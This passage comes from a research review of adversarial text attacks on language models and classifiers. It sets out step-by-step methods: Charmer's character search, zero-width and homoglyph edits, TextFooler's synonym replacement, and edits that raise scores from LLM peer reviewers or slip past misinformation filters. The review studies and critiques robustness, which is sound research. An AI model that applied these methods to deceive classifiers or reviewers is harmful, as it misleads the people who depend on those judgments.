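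The rest of the sentence also helps models interpret a misspelled word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models for the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They tested each model only on questions it answered correctly without typos. With one typo in an important word, accuracy was 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version.

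They then looked for neurons (single units inside the model) that respond to typos. As a control, they split the correctly spelled word into as many pieces as the misspelled one. For example, they split "young" into "y" and "oung" because "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers, which combine information from across the sentence. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. But it also lowered accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than correct spelling.

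Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced the repair in five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model on a damaged text, replaced parts of its hidden states with those from the clean text, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed. In early layers, replacing the states at the damaged words had the most effect. In later layers, replacing those at the undamaged words mattered more, and finally those at the position where the model produces its answer. By then, replacing the states at the damaged words no longer fixes the problem, because the effects of the damage have spread to other positions.

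Even large commercial models often fail to recover from such edits. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put a random keyboard error into 10% of the words in four sets of questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

### Charmer: searching for the worst typo

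Random typos show what happens on average. To find the worst case, Abad Rocamora and colleagues built Charmer, an attack that runs on the target model itself and needs its label probabilities. It tries to raise

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \max_{\hat y \neq y} f_{\hat y}(S) - f_y(S),$$

the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the right label $y$. The label flips once this passes zero. The search has four steps:

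1. Go through every position in the text, meaning each character, each gap between characters and both ends. Put a space there and record $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest values.
3. At each of these, try every character that occurs in the dataset, as well as a deletion, and keep the edited text with the highest $\mathcal{L}$.
4. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the edited text, up to a limit of 10 edits (20 for news articles).

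The first two steps save a lot of queries. Film-review sentences in the test had 214 positions on average. If the dataset contained 70 different characters, trying every character in every position would take about 15,000 queries per edit, while Charmer would need about 1,600.

The table compares Charmer with two earlier attacks: DeepWordBug, which also edits characters, and TextFooler, which replaces words. It gives each attack's success rate, with the average edit distance in brackets. The success rates appear to be percentages of the texts that the model classified correctly before the edit.

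| Target and task | Charmer | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 100% (1.5) | 81.4% (3.7) | 95.2% (17.2) |
| BERT, news topics | 98.5% (3.7) | 60.5% (11.8) | 79.0% (53.2) |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, film reviews | 95.5% (2.6) | 50.8% (5.2) | 85.8% (20.9) |

For Llama 2, they used a faster version that keeps only one position.

For every film-review sentence that BERT classified correctly, Charmer found an edit, usually one or two characters long, that made BERT get it wrong. The result is striking, but BERT and Llama 2 are old models, and Charmer checks every candidate on the target, which an attacker with a proxy can't do. A one-letter edit can also change a sentence's meaning, for example by turning "dull" into "full". Abad Rocamora and colleagues used software to measure how similar the edited reviews were to the originals, and the average score was 0.90 out of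 1.

Another test held Charmer to stricter rules meant to keep each word readable. It could not change a word's first or last letter, edit a word twice, change words of fewer than four letters or use anything but lowercase English letters. It still succeeded on 96.7% of the reviews, with an average edit distance of 1.9. BERT's weakness therefore didn't depend on unusual characters or edits to short words.

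### Lost answers and token growth

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and Akhil P, November 2026) relates the damage from character edits directly to tokens. The study tested Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that receives a text, a question and a list of options with short descriptions, and gives each option a probability. Laya builds on an encoder, the same general type of model as BERT, and doesn't generate text. The test set had 566 items with 3 to 12 options each. A language model wrote the texts and the correct labels.

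The two authors applied 16 kinds of character edit to every item. They didn't search for the most damaging positions or rank the words. Success here means a label flip. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned, with 87.1% accuracy on clean text, lost the following shares of its right answers:

| Edit | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters (wide forms meant for East Asian text) | 71% |
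| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Greek look-alikes, 30% setting | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes, 10% setting | 5.7% |
| A character that reverses the direction of writing | 2.6% |

The more tokens an edit added, the more answers the model lost. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.96 for this version, 0.95 for the public one and 0.93 for a multilingual one.

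Three things make these correlations less conclusive. All three versions come from the same base model, so they are hardly independent tests. The edits that add the most tokens also tend to change the most characters, as the two Cyrillic rows show, so token growth may partly reflect how heavily the text was edited. Laya can also process only 512 tokens at a time, so an edit that multiplies the tokens could cut off the end of a longer text.

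Extra length alone probably isn't the cause. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with harmless padding on 500 school-level maths problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

| Change to the problem | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

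This table is weak evidence by itself. Keyboard errors did slightly more harm than padding of the same length, but swaps did less, even though they broke up just as many tokens. In the paper's main experiment, the same rate of typos lowered this model's score by 18 points for keyboard errors and 28 for swaps, far more than in this table.

Zhu and colleagues' regression on 4,160 examples is more convincing. Broken tokens were the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong, with an odds ratio of 1.93. Controlling for the number of added tokens raised the ratio to 2.84, and added tokens no longer predicted errors. So token growth in Khan and Akhil P's data probably matters because it reflects how many words have broken up.

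Even the number of broken tokens is an imperfect measure of how much an edit affects a model. Tao and colleagues found that, at the same token-edit distance, removing words moved a model's internal representation of a sentence about three times as far as misspelling them. A misspelled word still contains clues to the original, whereas the model can infer a missing word only from context.

### What counts as a small edit?

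An attack is supposed to make a small change, but studies measure size differently. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) picks look-alike characters that people can easily read and that chatbots fail to identify when asked, instead of counting characters or tokens. This test is rough because a chatbot that can't identify a character might still guess the word it appears in.

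| Study | Characters | Tokens | Human legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | share mistyped | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues | typos per sentence | – | whether people notice |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | edit distance | – | optional rules for each word |
| Tao and colleagues | share replaced | token-edit distance | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | one per chosen word | broken and added tokens | – |
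| Khan and Akhil P | kind and share of edits | growth in number | assumed |
| *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation* | – | – | main limit |

The measures can disagree completely. Putting a zero-width space after every character of "a dull film" takes 11 insertions, so the edit distance equals the length of the text. Almost every token changes, but a reader sees no difference. The edit would therefore break a strict limit on character changes but satisfy any limit on legibility. Khan and Akhil P assume that readers can't see any of their character edits, but this is wrong for full-width letters, which are visibly wider.

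Accents cause the opposite problem, because a small edit can change a word's meaning. In Romanian, "în" means "in" but "in" means "flax", and "fată" means "a girl" but "fata" means "the girl". *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, gives these as examples of what the models have to learn. Romanian texts often lack accents, so a missing accent usually doesn't change the meaning, but sometimes it is the only difference between two words. The edit distance is 1 and the result is an ordinary word, so neither counting changed characters nor looking for broken tokens would identify the change as serious. In *TokSuite*, models lose an average of 44% of their accuracy when accents are changed in languages other than English, about twice as much as with typos and similar noise.

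A short edit can also make a word unreadable. Two keyboard errors turn "bad" into "vsd", which few people could decipher without context. A fixed limit on edit distance treats this the same as "disapointimg", which is also two edits from "disappointing" but is easy to read.

Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. With one typo in the word that mattered most to BERT, people noticed it in about 16 of 100 sentences. With five typos, they noticed at least one in about 19 sentences if the typos were in important words, but in 41 if they were in unimportant ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that errors in very common words such as "it" are easier to notice. The most damaging typos were thus also the hardest to notice. However, the test measured whether people noticed typos, not whether they could still read the words. To show that an edit is harmless to human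 readers, a study would have to ask people to label the edited text, and count a model's error only if they still label it correctly.

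## Replacing words

A spell checker can undo many typos, but it generally won't flag a correctly spelled replacement. A common replacement also consists of tokens the model saw often in training, so a wrong answer can't be due to a typo splitting the word into unusual tokens. The main difficulty is finding a word that changes the model's answer without changing the meaning of the text.

### Where replacements come from

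One source is a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. The usual measure of closeness for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Ordinary word vectors also put "good" near "bad", because people use both in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler therefore uses vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. But each word still has the same vector in every sentence, so the method can suggest a synonym for the wrong sense. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where the method may suggest "broke" for "poor".

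The BAE attack hides the important word and uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the gap. These replacements can change the sentence's meaning. For example, BERT may well produce "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore drops any replacement that is a different part of speech from the original word or makes the sentence too dissimilar to the original.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) leaves the word visible instead. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but when BERT can see "cat", it suggests words closer in meaning. This also saves time, because a single run of BERT produces candidates for every word in the text. BERT still suggests antonyms, so the attack removes them with a dictionary for sentiment tasks.

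WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. PWWS, the attack by Ren and colleagues, uses WordNet but pools the synonyms from a word's different senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) illustrates the problem using the sentence "I highly recommend it" from a review. WordNet's only synonym for this sense of "recommend" is "commend". "Urge" and "advocate" belong to another sense, as in a travel agent recommending that people stay at home, but PWWS treats all three as candidates.

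Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news articles. Only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% belonged to a different one. In one headline, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos". They also sorted the top 30 candidates from the other sources, again for news articles:

| Average number among 30 candidates | Word vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
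|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Checking replacements against WordNet is a strict test. Replacing "dull" with "awful" keeps a film review negative, for example, although the two aren't synonyms. Nobody rated the words in the last row, and the candidates haven't been filtered. Still, so few of them are real synonyms that an attack depends heavily on its filters.

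### TextFooler's replacement step

TextFooler starts with the word that has the highest deletion score and works down the ranking. For each word, Jin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Compare the word's vector with every other vector in the vocabulary, and keep up to 50 words with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
2. Drop the candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the text. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the original and the edited text into vectors. Drop the candidate if their cosine similarity is below a threshold.
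4. Run the target model on each edited text that is left.
5. If any candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, use the one that most lowers the probability of the right label, and go on to the next word.

With $X_c$ for the text containing candidate $c$, $Y$ for the right label and $F_Y$ for its probability, the choice in the last step is

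$$c^* = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{c:\,F(X_c) \neq Y} \text{Sim}(X, X_c) & \text{if some candidate changes the label} \\[4pt] \arg\min_{c} F_Y(X_c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the target model labels the review "a dull film with a good cast" negative with a probability of 0.88, and the vectors give "boring", "drab", "blunt" and "dullness" as replacements for "dull". The part-of-speech check removes "dullness", and the sentence check removes "blunt". "Boring" lowers the probability to 0.85 and "drab" lowers it to 0.60. Neither changes the label, so TextFooler puts in "drab" and moves on to "film". Replacing "film" with "flick" lowers the probability to 0.44, and "picture" lowers it to 0.47. Both change the label to positive, so TextFooler picks whichever keeps the sentence closer to the original, even if that is "picture", which lowers the probability less.

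TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" in a review that called computer-animated faces "very expressive". Without the sentence check, it chose "diction", which makes no sense there. But the check doesn't limit the attack much, since removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews only from 11.5% to 6.2%.

### Results on BERT

In 2019, Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on 1,000 random texts from each of several datasets. They fine-tuned a separate BERT model for each task and set no fixed limit on the attack's queries.

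| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

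The percentages of changed words can be misleading because reviews differ in length. On IMDB, the attack changes about 13 words per review, compared with three or four in a short MR review, but the 13 words are a smaller share of the text (6.1%). Over a thousand queries per review is also a lot for an attacker who pays for each query or wants to avoid notice. On fake news, the attack easily made the model classify real articles as fake, but making it classify fake articles as real was much harder.

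Two native English speakers judged 100 film-review sentences and TextFooler's edited versions of them. Their labels for the original and edited versions matched in 92% of cases. Grammar scored 4.22 out of 5 for the originals and 4.01 for the edited sentences. Similarity scored 0.91, where 1 means "similar", 0.5 "ambiguous" and 0 "dissimilar". These are good results, but the edits targeted an older type of network than BERT, which took slightly more word changes to fool.

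Jin and colleagues also list typical failures. In a sentence about a man who shows the ransom money, the attack replaces "shows" with "testify". In another task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence says a kid is running, replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second changes the correct answer, because the kid may not be a girl.

BERT-Attack did better on the same IMDB test. It cut BERT's accuracy to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words, and needed 454 queries per review. One of its edits turned "I highly recommend it" into "I inordinately recommend it", which is odd but still praise, and made the model label a positive review negative. Li and colleagues asked three people to label reviews, and the majority label was right for 91% of the originals and 85% of the edited ones. On pairs of sentences it fell from 90% to 70%, so many of those edits had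 probably changed the answer or made it unclear. One edit changed a sentence's meaning by turning "Some rooms have balconies" into "Many rooms have balconies".

BAE's replacements read more naturally than TextFooler's but were less effective against BERT. On short film reviews, they cut BERT's accuracy to 44.1%, while TextFooler cut it to 30.7% in the same study. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT don't greatly change what a fine-tuned BERT computes, since the two models started from the same parameters. BAE can also insert a new word next to the one it replaces, and doing both cut accuracy to 19.2%.

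For the review "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE changed "film" to "movie" and "many" to "enough". Both versions fooled the model, but only BAE's is grammatical. In a human test on three datasets, people recognised the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of texts with BAE's replacements, 79% to 83% of those with TextFooler's, and 90% to 96% of unedited texts.

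### Do the replacements keep the meaning?

The main objection to these results is that many of the edits change the meaning or read badly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a film review's praise from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake.

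People rated whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". This is much worse than the 0.91 for similarity, and the wording of the question may explain part of the gap. People may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. In half of the edited texts, a grammar checker also found more errors than in the originals.

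Morris and colleagues then tightened the filters. From human ratings, they set the minimum similarity at 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentences, and they rejected any replacement that introduced an error according to the grammar checker. (Their figure for TextFooler's own word threshold is 0.5, not the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' description.) The search itself stayed the same. The success rates below are for attacks on BERT:

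| Reviews | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |

The word-vector threshold accounts for most of the fall in success. Without it, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check. So most of TextFooler's success came from replacements that the strict word threshold rules out. This fits the estimate in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that nearly all successful attacks of this kind fail to preserve the meaning.

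But fair attacks could succeed more than 10.6% of the time. A strict threshold rejects some good replacements, and a better way of finding synonyms might raise the success rate. An edit can also lose some of the original meaning and still leave a review plainly negative, so that a positive label would be wrong.

The strict filters also have flaws. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of the same word tend to have closer vectors than true synonyms do, so a high threshold favours changes such as "film" to "films". One such edit, "Skip the films and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", changed BERT's label. The edit is small and arguably fair, but "films" is not a synonym of "film". Many edits of this type break the grammar, and the checker often misses them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported only 0.97 errors. The absence of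 new reported errors under the strict filters is therefore weak evidence that the grammar is good.

Sentence similarity is also a poor guide to meaning. Even when Chiang and Lee replaced words in news articles with random common ones, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Attacks often set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower, so a replacement with the opposite meaning can pass.

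### One word against misinformation filters

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an attack that follows several partly edited texts at once. The extended attack hides a word and takes replacements from RoBERTa's predictions for it, and it can also delete words. They tested it on five tasks, including spotting propaganda and checking claims against Wikipedia, with three target models per task. It changed the label in 97% of cases.

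Their counts imply that about 2,350 of the 6,503 successful attacks, or 36%, needed only one substitution. They describe these as the majority, but one is only the most common number of changed words.

In a human evaluation, only 7% of the edited texts judged kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% became nonsense. For example, a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". Almost all the judged texts came from the attack on one model, a RoBERTa classifier hardened against attacks, and all were from the fact-checking task, where changing a single word can easily make a true claim false. Yet the attack on that model had an average software-calculated score of 0.84 out of 1 for preserving meaning. The searches averaged about 500 to 15,000 queries per text, depending on the task and target.

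### Edits aimed at AI peer reviewers

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested edits on generative models acting as peer reviewers of scientific papers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1, all now old. Each wrote a review and gave the paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as clarity and originality. The goal of the attacks was to raise the total score.

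A whole paper is too long to search, so Lin and colleagues first had the model review the unedited paper. They then edited only the passages that matched wording in the review. For the attacks that rank words, they considered at most the 50 most important. They counted an attack as successful if the total score rose by at least one point.

The table gives results for 523 papers from a machine-learning conference. The size of an edit is the number of changed characters divided by the average length of the old and new sentences, counting only sentences that changed. It can exceed 100% if an attack rewrites the whole sentence. The last column shows how often people who knew a paper had been edited found the edited paragraph.

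| Attack | What it changes | Size of edit | Success across the four models | Paragraph found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | punctuation inside words | 0.7% | 77–87% | 69% |
| DeepWordBug | letters | 0.9% | 81–91% | 96% |
| TextFooler | words | 7.6% | 85–92% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | words | 13.6% | 71–90% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | whole sentences, into biblical style | 131% | 82–92% | 21% |

Replaced words were thus much harder to find than typos, even though the edits were larger. But an edit that people overlook can still change what a paper claims. In one example, BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which means the opposite. Software rated BERT-Attack's changed sentences as almost identical in meaning to the originals, with an average score of 0.98.

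The success rates probably overstate the effect of the edits. The model's setting allowed some randomness, so the same paper could get different scores on different runs. The attacks tried about 25 to 70 versions of each paper and kept the one with the highest total. With enough attempts, even an unedited paper could gain a point by chance. Picking the best of 392 responses in the jailbreak study has the same problem.

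Two results fit this explanation. The average gain was small, between 2.4 and 4.7 points out of a possible 80, and tiny punctuation changes did nearly as well as rewriting whole sentences. Lin and colleagues found that the gains were statistically significant, but picking the highest of many noisy scores would also produce a significant gain. They report no control in which the models score unchanged papers as many times as the edited ones. Such a control would show how much of the gain comes from the edits.

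## What ranking words costs and gains

An attack needs queries to the target model and, if it uses a proxy model, computing time to train and run it. Both cost money. Queries usually matter most, because a service can charge for each one and may notice a user who sends hundreds of nearly identical texts. Ranking words takes additional queries or computing time, and in return the attacker hopes to flip more labels or change fewer words.

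### How queries grow with the length of the text

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ allowed replacements. Since every word can also stay as it is, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions. For a 20-word review with 10 replacements per word, there are more than $10^{20}$ versions, so no attack can try them all.

An unranked greedy search tries every replacement of every word, keeps the single best edit and starts again with the remaining words. The first edit takes $WT$ queries, the second $(W-1)T$, and so on. If the search ends up changing every word, the total is

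$$T\,\big(W + (W-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{T\,W(W+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the number of words. A ranked search spends $W$ queries on deleting each word once. It then goes down the list and tries $T$ replacements per word, which takes at most $W + WT$ queries.

Most attacks stop before editing every word. Suppose a review has $W = 200$ words, each word has $T = 10$ possible replacements, and the label flips after 10 edits. The unranked search, which tests every replacement for every unedited word before each edit, needs 19,550 queries. The ranked search needs 300, including 200 to rank the words. A search that takes the words in random order skips those 200 queries, so it could edit 30 words with 300 queries. Ranking saves queries compared with random order only if it avoids more than $W/T$ edits, which is 20 in this example.

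### Ranked order against random order

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods under identical rules for replacements. Earlier papers had often changed the search and the rules together, so a higher success rate could have come from looser rules. Yoo and colleagues took replacements from three sources: word vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. Every replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the edited text had to stay similar to the original text. Replacements found with word vectors also needed a vector similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word.

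The table shows success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. Beam search is a greedy search that follows several partly edited texts at once (eight in this case). Particle swarm optimization repeatedly changes and recombines a population of 60 edited texts.

| Search | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |
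| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Greedy, unranked | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Gradient ranking | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |

With HowNet, deletion ranking came within two points of the unranked search's success rate while using a tenth of the queries.

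Deletion ranking looks less useful when compared with random order. It added 19.6 points with HowNet, but only 3.8 with word vectors and 0.4 with WordNet, and it took 85 to 128 more queries per success. In the same order, the differences were 4.8, −0.6 and 0.6 points on short film reviews, and 2.2, 0.2 and 0.5 on pairs of sentences. Differences of half a point could easily be due to chance.

Ranking reduced the number of edits. Among Yelp reviews that every method flipped, deletion ranking with HowNet changed 5.1% of the words, while random order changed 7.5%. An attacker who wants the edits to go unnoticed might still find ranking worthwhile even if the success rate stayed the same.

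The best method also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. With very few queries, editing words in random order worked better than ranking them by deletion, which uses one query per word before making any edit. Deletion worked better when more queries were allowed.

The gradient row shows that even a perfect copy of the target doesn't guarantee a useful word ranking. The gradient scores come from the target's own parameters, so they show what this method could achieve on a proxy identical to the target. With HowNet, ranking by gradient beat random order by 5.3 points on Yelp. On sentence pairs, it did much worse than random order, 68.4% against 82.6%. Other attribution methods may do better, because Yoo and colleagues used only the size of the gradient, which doesn't distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it.

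### Why the gain depends on the allowed replacements

When the rules allow very few replacements, the order in which the attack tries words hardly matters, because it can try every replacement. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted the neighbours in the word vectors that Yoo and colleagues used. The average word had 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more, and the other rules exclude some of these. So a 20-word review may have only a handful of words that the attack can change.

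The order in which words are edited also has little effect on success when almost any edit is allowed. When Berger and colleagues removed all the rules and gave each word 50 neighbours, deletion ranking flipped the predicted label of 99.8% of short film reviews, and random order flipped 99.6%. Ranking now reduced the number of queries from 173 to 148, because each avoided edit saved up to 50 queries. It also lowered the share of changed words from 20.2% to 16.4%.

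So ranking can raise the success rate mainly between these extremes, where the attack has plenty of replacements but can't use them all. The similarity rule limits how much the whole text can change, and each edit uses up some of that limit. With HowNet, random order probably used much of it on words that didn't matter. This can't be the full explanation, because the WordNet attacks had a similar rule and gained almost nothing from ranking. HowNet probably also offered more replacements, since random order needed 279 queries per success with HowNet and only 118 with WordNet.

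*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) compares deletion, which ranks words by removing them one at a time, with a less accurate method that needs fewer queries. BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the model's confidence more, and splits that half again until one word remains. Finding the first word in a text of $W$ words takes about $2\log_2 W$ queries. On IMDB film reviews, it took 17 queries on average, against 231 for deletion. But in 583 of 1,000 reviews, deletion's top word was not among BinarySelect's top ten.

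They attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with both rankings on IMDB. When the attack could change at most 15 words, deletion's better ranking cut the model's accuracy to 37.2%, 21 points lower than BinarySelect's 58.2%. Without a limit, the results were almost the same, at 3.4% for deletion and 3.8% for BinarySelect. BinarySelect even needed more queries than deletion in the unlimited case, 526 against 407, because it had to search the text again for each further word.

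The case with a limit applies to an attacker who prepares a few edits on a proxy and submits the text once. The ranking matters here because the attacker can't try words further down the list if the first edits fail.

### Learning the ranking on a proxy model

A proxy can remove the ranking queries. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains one on texts from a similar domain, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on IMDB film reviews. In this proxy, a selector picks a fixed number of words $X_S$ from each text, and a classifier predicts the label $Y$ from those words alone. The selector is trained to maximize the mutual information $I(X_S; Y)$, which measures how much the chosen words reveal about the label. The attack then discards the classifier and ranks words by the selector's scores.

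Against BERT on IMDB, this lowered the average number of queries by 11%, from TextFooler's 980.5 to 873.5. The model's accuracy after the attack was about the same, 11.3% compared with 11.9%, but the average number of changed words rose from 18.7 to 22.

The saving is small because Explain2Attack replaces only the first half of TextFooler. For each word on the list, it still tests the replacements on the target. An IMDB review has 215 words on average, so the ranking accounts for roughly 215 of TextFooler's 980.5 queries:

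| | TextFooler | Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking queries | about 215 | 0 |
| Replacement queries | about 765 | 873.5 |
| Words changed | 18.7 | 22 |
| Replacement queries per changed word | about 41 | about 40 |

Both attacks use about 40 queries for each word they change. The proxy's ranking made the attack change 3.3 more words, which used up half of the queries it had saved. On short film reviews, there were only about 20 ranking queries to save, and the extra edits took slightly more than that, so the total rose from 181.6 to 184.1. Hossam and colleagues also measure efficiency by queries per changed word, reporting 52.5 for TextFooler and 39.7 for their own attack on IMDB. This measure is misleading because an attack can improve it by changing more words.

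The paper compares Explain2Attack with TextFooler but not with an attack that tries words in random order, which would have avoided the same 215 queries. The results therefore can't show whether the selector's scores ranked words better than chance.

There is better evidence on that point in Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. They ranked words by the attention weights of a small network trained on a different dataset from the target's, with Yelp standing in for IMDB and the other way round. Their full method multiplies each weight by the largest drop in confidence that a sample of the word's synonyms causes in the target. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the share of changed words in brackets:

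| Texts | Random order | Attention only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5% (13.3%) | 94.0% (9.3%) | 96.4% (7.5%) |
| Yelp | 87.3% (15.0%) | 91.0% (11.0%) | 92.6% (9.8%) |
| Sentence pairs | 88.8% (14.3%) | 92.4% (11.7%) | 95.1% (9.6%) |

Compared with random order, a proxy trained on other data raised the success rate by about 3.6 points and lowered the number of changed words by between a fifth and a third, a modest but consistent gain. The attention-only version used 851 queries per IMDB review, while random order used 508. This is hard to explain, because attention weights need no queries to the target and the attack changed fewer words.

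A proxy might rank words better if it learned from the target's answers. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information*, trained the selector to match the target's output probabilities instead of the labels in the proxy's dataset. They tested this on two older types of network. When the target labelled the proxy's own training texts, the average number of queries fell by 4% to 14% in three of four cases but rose from 440 to 653 in the fourth. When the target labelled 5,000 texts from its own test set instead, the average fell by 5% and 3% in two cases and barely changed in the others.

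These averages don't include the queries used for training. In the better of the last two cases, the attack saved 20 queries per review. If training took one query for each of the 5,000 texts, the attacker would have to attack about 250 reviews to save as many queries as training used.

### Saving queries on replacements

Most of the queries go to trying replacements, so reducing those can save more. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) records how much each replacement lowered the target's confidence in earlier texts. When a word comes up again, the attack takes the replacement at the 30% mark of the past ranking as a benchmark and tries only those whose past effect was significantly larger in a statistical test. This cut queries by 32.6% on average compared with TextFooler. For BERT on IMDB, queries fell from 694 to 502, while accuracy after the attack was 11.7% instead of 11.2%.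 The record starts out empty, so it is useful only to someone who attacks many texts.

(The TextFooler baseline for BERT on IMDB ranges from 694 queries in this paper to 1,134 in the original, so savings are comparable only within a study.)

Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, also learn from past queries, including failed ones. They train a simple model to predict which words occur in successful attacks and use its weights to rank the words in new texts. To replace a word, they try synonyms that shift its vector in a direction similar to that of the best previous edit. On IMDB, the two changes together reduced TextFooler's queries from 1,134 to 404.

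They credit most of this to the ranking, which by itself cut queries by 704, to 430, compared with 829 for the replacement rule. This is puzzling because deletion ranking uses only about 215 queries on such a review, so the rest of the saving must come from fewer replacement queries. Yet the share of changed words rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. The paper's headline reduction of 3 to 30 times is also misleading for TextFooler, where the factor was between 1.8 and 2.8. The largest reductions were for a slower type of search.

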